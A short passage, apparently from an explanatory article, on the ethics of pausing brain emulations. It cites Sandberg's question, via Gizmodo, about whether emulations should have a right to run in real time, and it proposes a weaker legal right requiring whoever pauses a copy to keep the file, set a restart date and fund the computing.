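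Pausing avoids some of this, because the copy can resume where it stopped. The copy would not notice the gap, but its friends would have grown older, and a company could pause a troublesome copy indefinitely without admitting to deleting it. Gizmodo reports that Sandberg has asked whether emulations should have a right to run in real time, so that they can take part in ordinary society. The law could instead grant a weaker right that would be easier to enforce, requiring whoever pauses a copy to keep the file, set a restart date, and put aside money in advance for the computing.
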